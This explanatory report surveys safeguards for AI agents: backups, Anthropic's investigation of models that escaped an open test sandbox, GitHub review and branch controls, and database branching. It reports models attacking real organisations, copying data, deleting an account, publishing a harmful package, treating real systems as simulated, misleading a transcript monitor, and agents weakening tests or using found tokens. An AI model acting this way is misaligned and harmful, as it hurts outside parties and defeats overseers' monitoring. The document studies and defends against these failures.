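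The delay also applies only to deleting a volume, not to deleting the data inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a company's bookings, customers and financial records to a command run within the database. The volume was intact, so the delay didn't apply. The customer pointed to the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. The accepted reply was that Railway's safeguards didn't cover commands inside a database and that only backups set up in advance could have helped. In September 2026, Railway's support bot gave a similar answer in *Volume data loss*, where a customer had found empty tables on a healthy volume.

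The feature Railway released in May addresses this kind of loss. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, the feature can recreate a database as it stood at any moment in roughly the past four weeks. It builds the restored version as a separate service, so the owner can copy missing rows back without erasing newer ones. But the owner has to turn it on before the accident, because it can't restore a database to a time before the first backup.

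Railway's guide still warns that wiping a volume deletes its ordinary backups, and that only copies stored elsewhere survive if a volume or project is deleted. It suggests exporting the database every night at 3 a.m. If an agent then deletes the volume at 6 p.m., the company loses fifteen hours of bookings, far less than the three months PocketOS lost but still enough to leave some drivers without a car. The guide also recommends occasionally restoring a copy into a scratch database to check that the backup works and measure how long recovery takes.

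A copy stored elsewhere must also be safe from the credential that could delete the original. Railway's guide offers a choice between a separate storage area at Railway and one at another provider. An account token may well reach the storage at Railway. It may also reach the other provider's storage indirectly, because the export program runs at Railway and keeps that provider's password in its settings. PocketOS's agent had already searched unrelated files for a token. It is safer to give the export program a password that allows it to add new copies but not to delete or overwrite old ones.

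## Anthropic's security tests: an isolated environment that was connected to the internet

PocketOS's agent wrongly guessed that deleting a volume would affect only staging. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which the testers gave the agent the false assumption. They told Claude, Anthropic's own model, in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was open, and Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations while treating them as part of the exercise.

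### What a sealed environment has to guarantee

To choose suitable safeguards, Anthropic measures how well a model can break into computer systems before releasing it. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine. The instructions don't specify a method.

Anthropic runs these tests without the filters that block such behaviour in released models, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The environment has to provide the protection instead, by being sealed so that nothing the model does can affect anyone outside, even if the model is more capable or more reckless than expected. An attack on a made-up company is harmless as long as the seal holds, but if it fails, the unfiltered model could carry out its instructions to attack against any real system it can reach.

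### How the connection stayed open

Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests, supplied the environments. Machines in the exercise had live internet access without either company knowing, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between them. The sentence in the prompt describing the network could not block that access, so it offered no more protection than Lemkin's code freeze on Replit.

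A quick test from the model's own machine might not have exposed the mistake, because in at least one exercise the route to the internet ran through the machines Claude was supposed to attack. Anthropic says checking every path beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would both have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, and that barrier held. The tests instead harmed organisations that had no part in them.

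### The search for other cases

Anthropic started its review and stopped all its security evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Fortune (2026) describes a run as a single test session in a controlled environment that logs the model's actions. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, and four of those runs hit the same company. It contacted two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had detected anything.

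Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but testers repeat these exercises so often that even rare failures will occur. Testers also can't count on victims to alert them, since these organisations didn't. The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs since April, but the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

In its follow-up assessment of 9 September, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent for the July search of its records, and that the search missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

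Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but four are too few to show how often it would miss one.

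The four incidents began and ended differently:

| Model | Why it went beyond the exercise | Effect on outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not quit | It entered an outside system and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | It copied user data and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
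| Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software registry | It published a harmful package that 15 outside systems ran, and reached a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It entered one unrelated organisation's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

### What the models did when their targets looked real

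Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noticed early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack, and called this "NOT okay". It then went back to believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026, which it took for a staged date. The research model also treated real systems as simulated for most of its run, but stopped when it saw that a machine it had entered was unrelated to the exercise.

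The research model was the newest of the three. In July, Anthropic wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The models had faced different tasks and seen different evidence, and one good decision is a weak indication of what a model usually does.

Later experiments justified the warning. Anthropic restarted the research model many times from the point where it had recognised the real company, and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed away in only 5.5% of these replays, so the company may have been lucky in the original run. The model might have stopped later in some of the other replays, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was.

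### From a setup failure to biased reasoning

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had been misinformed and it was arguably reasonable for them to take real systems for simulated ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise says that the environment gave the model false information by accident and the model believed it.

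By September, Anthropic was no longer sure that the model had believed it. The open connection was still the immediate cause, but Anthropic now also identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning (a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the task continue) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task). Anthropic admitted that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. The explanations that the Replit and PocketOS agents gave for their deletions are weak evidence for the same reason.

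To test how well Mythos 5 could judge the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own. The copies said 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so at only 1% of its actions. The copies had to answer the question, while the original could ignore it and did so about a quarter of the time. That explains only part of the gap, because the original described the results as part of the simulation at 72% of its actions.

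In another experiment, Anthropic returned Mythos 5 to the moment when it was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the attack about 45% of the time with or without the new evidence. This result is harder to reconcile with an honest mistake. If the model had attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, doubting that should have made attacks rarer.

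When the output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Opus 4.7 accepted that the company was real but mistakenly assumed it had permission to act against it. It did so in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old made almost no difference, because the model already believed the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read information and changed nothing. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

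Anthropic did not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but it suspects that one of its training decisions made it worse in Mythos 5. It had prepared exercises that set a model impossible tasks and rewarded it for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of such exercises scored better on biased reasoning.

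The two views are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. The September findings show that the model's own judgement is a poor second barrier when a seal fails. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own experiments, in which AI graders classified many of the responses. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees.

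### Why a false assurance makes a leak worse

If the operator has told an agent that everything around it is simulated, every sign that it has reached a real system becomes less convincing. A stranger's customer records would normally give the agent a reason to stop, but after that assurance they look like test data, because test designers do add realistic details. When security companies' scanners installed Mythos 5's package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

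Replays of the research model show that a stated belief can strongly affect what a model does. Anthropic inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning, at the point where it had originally recognised the real company. The model always backed away when the sentence said the situation was real, never when it said the internet was simulated, and 14% of the time when it was neutral.

Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulated, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation during training is usually right. Anthropic thinks this may bias its models towards the same assumption whenever they are uncertain. It also objects to the reasoning that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, because a model may be unable to tell whether it is in one.

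Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks that included warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. Those tasks differ from capture-the-flag exercises, but the result suggests one reason the assurance was so dangerous in Anthropic's tests. Claude had a plausible objective, to break in and find the flag, and the prompt did not define where the exercise ended.

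The false belief can also undermine a second safeguard, monitoring. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which looks for dangerous behaviour in transcripts, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. A monitor that accepts the agent's account of its situation will tend to repeat the agent's mistake, as will a manager who approves a change based on the agent's own summary.

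Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions rather than as claims. If someone misconfigures the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still tells the model what to do. The paper also recommends listing the permitted targets and actions in every prompt.

Better wording has limits, however. In the September experiments, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after reading it. The incidents ran to more than a thousand actions, so an instruction given at the start would have been far back in the transcript by the end.

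### Checking the seal before every test

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners who run security tests on its unreleased models to follow a set of practices, and says it follows them too. By default, the environment may connect only to the model, and the testers must verify this before every evaluation. The credentials for that connection stay outside the environment.

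The testers should also ask the model to look for a way out of the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally with a second sealed environment around the first. This can reveal weaknesses that a review of the settings would miss, although its reliability depends on the model trying as hard during this check as it would in the actual test.

While the real test runs, a monitor compares the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic with the permitted scope. If the model goes beyond that scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. Each run in the four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person would often have had time to intervene. Anthropic's own monitor can also block an attempted escape before it happens.

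Testers should also confirm that the model can complete the task, because an agent that cannot reach its target may look elsewhere, as the research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 did. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software blocked its command, and it tried seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered it a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working way to quit would be easy to add to any agent's environment, though it would not have helped with Opus 4.7, whose target was still running.

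The faults extended beyond one partner. Anthropic searched transcripts from its own recent evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used. None of them had let a model compromise a system outside the test environment.

### Realism against isolation

A sealed test leaves out the live internet access that attackers and ordinary agents both have. A model that would find a useful tool or document online may look less capable in such a test, and the developer may then choose safeguards that are too weak. In July, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

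The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case on 4 August. It had given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Checking that the test environment was isolated would not have prevented this, because the testers had chosen to leave the connection open. Anthropic now says that when an unreleased model needs the internet for such a test, it will work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its scope.

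An artificial internet avoids harm to outsiders but makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents in simulation, using a capture-the-flag task that could not be solved with permitted actions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took such actions only when they described the environment as simulated, which this time was correct. This could mean that they would also harm real systems they mistook for simulations, or that they had recognised a poor imitation. Anthropic says the rates are probably inflated because the program running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour.

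Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is limited evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested was linked to a choice the model made (cited in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

By October, Anthropic had moved further towards isolation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude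 Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Cutting internet access suits external effects like the submitted form, which stays with the agency that received it even if testers delete the whole environment. However, Anthropic can no longer use internal evaluations to observe directly how Claude behaves on live websites. The change Southern reports also covers only evaluations, but some of the actions happened while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their own work.

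## GitHub: coding agents that work on a branch and open a pull request

GitHub is a site where programmers store code and propose changes to it. Coding agents there usually work on a scratch branch and then open a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to merge the branch. Human programmers relied on pull requests long before agents did. This process can keep a bad change out of the main version, but only if a test or a reviewer detects the problem.

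### From a branch to the main code

Suppose the travel company asks an agent to add monthly invoices for corporate clients. The agent creates a branch, edits files and saves its work as commits, which are recorded sets of changes. It then opens a pull request, where GitHub shows the differences from the main branch line by line. If the agent changed forty lines, a reviewer can read those without reading the rest of the program.

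GitHub also runs the project's workflows, which are scripts that build, test or publish the program, and shows the results on the pull request. Reviewers comment, ask for changes or approve, and someone then merges the branch. In many companies the merge starts deployment to production, so it may be the last time a person looks at the code.

### What GitHub's own agent may do

Only people with write access to a project can start GitHub's agent, Copilot cloud agent, and it can push changes to only one branch. If someone calls the agent from an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch. Otherwise it gets a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/`. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that the agent cannot reach any repository (a project's store of code and history) other than the one it is working in.

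Only a person can mark the agent's draft pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. If the project requires approvals, the person who gave the agent its task cannot supply one, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Without that rule, a developer could request a change and approve it before any colleague had seen it. If the project requires no approvals, the developer can still merge the agent's work alone.

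By default, GitHub does not run workflows on the agent's changes until someone with write access clicks a button. This delays the test results that a reviewer would want, but testing a change means running code that the agent wrote, and workflows often have access to passwords and other secrets. A harmful change could use those credentials while the pull request was still waiting for review. GitHub tells reviewers to look especially closely at changes to the workflow files.

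Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this delay off. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges the security risk and describes the setting as an option for teams that want faster feedback. A team should find out what its workflows can access before turning the delay off.

GitHub also guards against attempts to manipulate the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a bug report. It filters out hidden characters and never passes the agent any comments from people without write access. Before the agent finishes, GitHub scans the code it wrote for security flaws, exposed passwords and vulnerable third-party packages. Each commit names Copilot as its author and links to a log of the session, which makes a bad change easier to trace.

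*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code come from the developer's own account. An agent with a developer's credentials can do whatever that account can do, which may include pushing straight to the main branch.

### What branch protection enforces

Branch protection closes that route. An administrator can require every change to the main branch to arrive by pull request, get approval from a set number of reviewers and pass particular tests. GitHub can also stop anyone from deleting the branch or rewriting its history. Its servers check these conditions at every attempted push or merge, so the rules, unlike Lemkin's code freeze on Replit, still hold if an agent ignores its instructions.

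A new repository has no protection rules until someone adds them. Administrators can bypass these rules unless another setting prevents it, and an agent using an administrator's token could do the same. An approval remains valid after new commits unless the team configures GitHub to discard it.

The required approval no longer has to come from a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot's review tool, which is separate from the cloud agent, could submit approvals that count toward the requirement. The feature is in public preview and off by default. In *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it better built than the headline suggests, but advises teams to consult someone outside the development team before enabling it.

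Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including the cloud agent. A team that enables approvals should therefore check whether a second person still has to approve code that Copilot wrote. Someone must still merge the cloud agent's drafts, but they can do so without reading the code.

### Recording an agent's writes before applying them

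GitHub Agentic Workflows is a separate system that runs an agent automatically, for instance whenever someone files a bug report. Its designers assumed that the agent would try to write things it shouldn't and would misuse the channels open to it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "stage and vet all writes" as one of their four principles.

The agent has only read access. To comment on a bug report, it submits a request, which a server in an isolated container records in a file. A second job, with write permission, then reads the file. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, this job checks that each request has the right structure, stays within the set limits and is on the list of permitted operations. It also removes potentially malicious content before carrying out the request. In an example from GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent requests a new issue, and a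 job with permission to write issues creates it.

PocketOS's agent was able to delete a volume because it found a token that allowed it to. An agent in this system doesn't hold a write credential, even for its own task. If it tries to post an apology on all 300 open bug reports and the team has set a limit of five comments, at most five reports will get one. However, the checks cannot verify that a comment is correct, so a wrong answer to a customer's question would pass them all.

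Teams can also preview what the agent would do. With `staged: true`, the workflow runs in full, but GitHub lists each write in a summary instead of making it, as GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes. This helps a team find mistakes in a new workflow, but it offers weaker assurance than a pull request, where the reviewer sees the actual change that GitHub will merge. Once the team turns the preview off, the agent runs again and may request different writes.

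### Two branches that pass alone and fail together

The travel company's code has a function called `nightly_price`, which returns a room's price before tax. The booking page calls the function and adds the 7% tourist tax, so a €100 room costs €107.

The company gives two agents separate tasks. The first moves the tax calculation into `nightly_price` and removes it from the booking page. The page still shows €107, and the tests pass. The second agent adds corporate invoices in a new file, which calls `nightly_price` and adds 7%. On its branch the function still returns €100, so the invoice comes to €107 and the tests pass too.

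Reviewers approve both pull requests. The two agents edited different files, so Git combines the branches without reporting a conflict. But the invoice code now adds 7% to a price that already includes the tax, so the client's bill comes to €114.49. Each agent's change was correct on its own branch, but neither reviewer saw the two changes combined.

The second agent's test would catch this if it ran on the merged code. GitHub can require that a branch include the latest main code before it merges, which forces that test to run again. This is slow in a busy project because each merge makes every other waiting branch out of date.

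A merge queue automates the same check. When a pull request is ready, it joins the queue, and GitHub builds a temporary branch that combines the main code, the changes ahead of it in the queue and the new change. GitHub then runs the required tests on that branch. Here, the first agent's change passes and merges. The second fails because its test expects €107 and gets €114.49, so GitHub removes it from the queue and the main branch keeps working. To save time, GitHub can test several combinations at once, assuming that the earlier changes will pass. If a change fails, GitHub has to rebuild and retest the combinations behind it.

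The queue catches only the faults that the tests catch. Programmers often replace one part of a program with a simple stand-in while they test another. If the invoice test used a stand-in for `nightly_price` that always returned €100, the test would pass on any branch, and the queue would merge the double tax. The queue would also miss the fault if the invoice program lived in a separate repository whose tests did not run. It does not reconcile two versions of a database's contents either. A test that fails at random can also remove a good change from the queue and delay everything behind it.

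### How many agent pull requests get through

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset used in much of the later research. It contained 456,535 pull requests from five agents in 61,453 repositories, collected up to 22 June 2025. The study compared 7,122 agent pull requests from popular projects with 6,628 human ones. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later version of the dataset with 932,791 pull requests, including 33,596 from repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users).

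In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) added 4,027 human pull requests to those 33,596 agent pull requests and followed the merged changes for 90 days. The table's merge rates for this sample are calculated from Kraishan's counts.

| Who wrote the change | Merged, 2025 sample | Median hours to merge, 2025 sample | Merged, later sample | Reverted within 90 days, later sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
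| Humans | 76.8% | 3.9 | 76.4% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 | 59.0% | 10.5% |

Codex's merge rate was below the human rate in one sample and above it in another, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking agents. In the 2025 sample, maintainers had neither merged nor rejected almost 30% of Copilot's pull requests, which lowers its merge rate. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) counted only closed pull requests that had received a review or comment from someone other than their creator, and found that maintainers had merged 68.0% of Copilot's.

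Agents also do different work from humans. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests in the 2025 sample and 7.8% of the human ones. Maintainers accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, perhaps because poorly worded documentation is unlikely to break the software.

A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer found a defect. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study that classified rejected agent pull requests by hand. The usual reasons were that reviewers had abandoned them, that they duplicated other work, or that builds or tests had failed. Merges are just as hard to interpret. Half of Codex's accepted pull requests merged within 18 minutes, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers trusted the code or had only skimmed it.

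### How many of them anyone reviews

In the 2025 sample, 58.2% of agent pull requests had no explicit review, compared with 75.3% of human ones. In the larger curated sample, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports a formal review on 24.2% of agent pull requests, and a review or comment from another account on 39.7%. These numbers understate how much code people read, because a developer who reads an agent's change and merges it may leave no record of reading it.

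Human review of agent pull requests may have become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full pull request histories of a sample of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human code.

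The person who launched the agent was the only reviewer for 40.1% of agent pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether the launcher counts as independent. GitHub's rule for Copilot treats the launcher as an author, which seems right when the main risk is a mistake in the request, though the launcher may still notice that the agent misunderstood it.

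Agarwal and colleagues also cite a contrary study by Yu and others, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they grew used to agents.

### What happens after the merge

Kraishan's revert rates suggest that agents differ more from one another than they do, as a group, from people. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, and Devin's somewhat more often than human changes. The rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. The measure is rough because Kraishan looked for commits that mentioned a revert in their message and touched the most-changed file in the pull request. This misses rewrites that don't mention a revert, and it could count the reversal of an unrelated change to the same file. People may also have given Codex easier tasks.

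In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones, but they made corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, to agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agent lines and 2.7% of the human lines. Automated scans also produced serious security warnings for agent code at 1.51 times the rate for human code.

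They then looked for project characteristics associated with heavier maintenance of agent code, and the share of pull requests merged without review had the strongest link. Each increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with roughly 6% more maintenance of agent code relative to human code. This is some of the most direct evidence that review helps, but it is weak, because the result only just reached statistical significance and the model explained 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also have poor tests or too few maintainers, which could explain the link.

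Findings about agent-written code can depend on how researchers measure it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and ran 88 versions of the analysis. Code from developer-supervised agents, mostly Copilot, tended to go unmodified for longer than human code. Devin's code looked worse than human code in 15 of 22 versions when they treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when they accounted for lines in the same repository changing together. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the finding about extra corrective work depended on how they classified each commit's purpose.

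Most of these pull requests date from 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the defect rates may no longer apply. The studies also provide little evidence of how many bad changes the tests and reviewers stop, since a revert shows only that one got through. To measure this, researchers would need to plant known faults in pull requests and count how many get caught.

### Vendor figures from inside companies

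The academic studies cover public projects. Two much-quoted figures about companies come from vendors that sell tools for the problems they report.

The first is a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review, human or AI. It comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from 22,000 developers on the platform that Faros sells for tracking engineering work. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when developers used AI least with the two when they used it most. Faros also found that the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and incidents per pull request by 242.7%.

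This is vendor data, and the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because teams may also have lost staff, taken on larger projects or changed their review policies between those quarters. Faros gives no starting level, so the 31.3% could mean a rise from 3% of pull requests to 4% or from 30% to 39%. If it refers to the number of unreviewed merges, part of the rise comes from an increase in total merges. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the figure mostly describes people who use AI tools.

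The second figure, that 78% of technology leaders report more production incidents, comes from New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026). New Relic, which sells monitoring software, commissioned a survey of 200 US managers and executives whose organisations use AI to write software. Of the respondents, 94% rated AI code above human code at review, and 62% said their teams often or always ship AI code without checking every line.

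New Relic presents the contrast as code that looks good in review and fails in production, but respondents reported a rise in incidents overall, not specifically in those caused by AI code. Nobody checked their impressions against incident records. Every organisation surveyed used AI, so there is no comparison group. They were also releasing features faster, and a company that ships twice as many changes will probably have more incidents even if each change is as safe as before.

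### Whether review can keep pace

An agent can write code faster than a person can understand it. Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, after submitting 176 in the previous three years. At ten minutes each, reading those 164 would take more than 27 hours. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In a 30 November post reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub says that human reviewers can't read every line.

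*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people no longer need to read most of the code because agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, faster and at larger scale. It would keep human oversight for lasting design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements the agent has never seen. Adoption is moving in that direction. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated reviews already outnumber human ones in repositories that adopt agents. In Faros' data, AI reviewed 25% of the pull requests.

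Automated reviewers are widely used, but all the tools that *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested in March did substantially worse than human reviewers, although they often wrote more comments. They rarely raised problems of design, maintainability or documentation, which tend to require knowledge of the project to spot. These tools have improved since. GitHub rebuilt its reviewer in November and added a tier that combines several independent AI reviewers, so the gap may be smaller now.

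A second weakness, harder to fix with a better model, is that the reviewer may share the writer's misunderstanding, in which case the review adds little. In the 2025 AIDev sample, Copilot's own reviewing bot wrote 91.0% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. The agent's description of its change can also mislead an AI reviewer, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. A team can reduce these risks by choosing an AI reviewer from another company and giving it the original request and the code, without the agent's summary.

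Tests avoid this problem if someone other than the agent wrote them. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can put the same error in both, as when the invoice test replaced the price function with a convenient stand-in. It can also weaken an existing test that its change would fail. People short of time may do better to read the test changes first, because changes must then pass those tests to get through the merge queue.

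Faros recommends reviewing every change, with the level of risk determining whether the reviewer is a person, an AI or both. At the travel company, an AI reviewer might be enough for a correction to the help pages. Even a one-line change to `nightly_price` should go to someone who knows which parts of the business use that price. Gradual rollout can then limit how many customers encounter faults that review misses.

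## Database branches for AI agents: copying, testing and merging data

A company's database may hold hundreds of gigabytes, and customers keep changing it while an agent works on a copy. Code is much smaller and changes only when someone edits it. Several products can now branch a large database in seconds, but moving the agent's changes back into production is harder. Replit's publish step avoids this problem by moving only the structure of the tables into production. That isn't enough for an agent that corrects prices or stock levels, because those changes are in the rows.

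### How a branch shares data with its parent

*Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that branching a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and used about 300 KB of extra storage. Copying the same table by writing out every row again took 115 seconds and used 34 GB.

The faster method is called copy-on-write. Databases store rows in fixed-size blocks called pages. According to Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?*, a new branch is only a pointer to the parent's state at one moment, so creating it copies no pages. When the agent changes a row, the database writes a new version of the page containing that row for the branch and leaves the parent's page unchanged. Databricks' *Branches* illustrates this with three blocks of data. After a change to the second block, the branch has its own version of that block and still shares the other two with the parent.

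Writes to production work the same way. When a customer buys something, production gets a new page and the branch keeps the old one, so the branch shows the database as it was when the agent started, however long the agent works.

A branch can also start from an earlier state of the database. If someone deleted a table at 10:23, Databricks lets the owner create a branch as of 10:22 and copy the table out of it. When an agent changes 1 GB on a branch of a 100 GB database, Databricks charges for about 1 GB of storage if the branch has an expiry date, but for the full size if it is permanent.

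### Three kinds of product

Neon, which hosts Replit's production databases, and Databricks' Lakebase both branch whole databases in Postgres, a widely used open-source database system. Each branch works like an ordinary database, with its own computing power and connection address. Neither product merges branches. Databricks can reset a branch to match its parent, but can't reset a parent to match a branch.

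Dolt is a database that keeps a history of its rows, much as Git does for lines of code. It can show how two branches differ and merge them.

Bauplan and lakeFS work with data lakes, which are large collections of files that analysts query as tables, usually to produce reports rather than to process orders. Programs change a table by writing new files instead of editing existing ones, so a new version of a table is mostly a new list of files.

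| Product | What it branches | How changes reach the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Neon, Lakebase | A whole Postgres database | The team reruns its scripts on the parent or, with Neon, replaces the parent's data |
| Dolt | A database with a history of its rows | Dolt merges rows and, where necessary, single cells |
| Bauplan | All the tables in a data lake | Bauplan merges new table versions, all at once |
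| lakeFS | The files in a data lake | lakeFS merges file by file |

### How often agents branch

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. The paper gives no counts or dates, so it isn't clear whether the ratios compare totals or averages per user. If both have the same basis, agents rolled back 2.5 times as often per branch as people did. The agents may have made more mistakes, or tried more things that they expected to discard.

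More recent figures also come from vendors. Sadalage and Hartman's *Enabling Evolutionary Database Development* reports about half a million new Neon branches a day, over 80% of them created by agents. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) says that agents now build 97% of database testing and development environments. These figures show that agents use branches heavily, but they don't measure how many of the agents' changes reach production or how many accidents the branches keep out of it.

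### What BranchBench measured

An agent may use many branches to try several solutions and keep the best. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether databases can handle this workload. It uses scripts to simulate agents. Each script creates a branch, changes its data or structure, runs queries to judge the result, and then keeps or discards the branch. The test data describes warehouses, customers, stock and orders.

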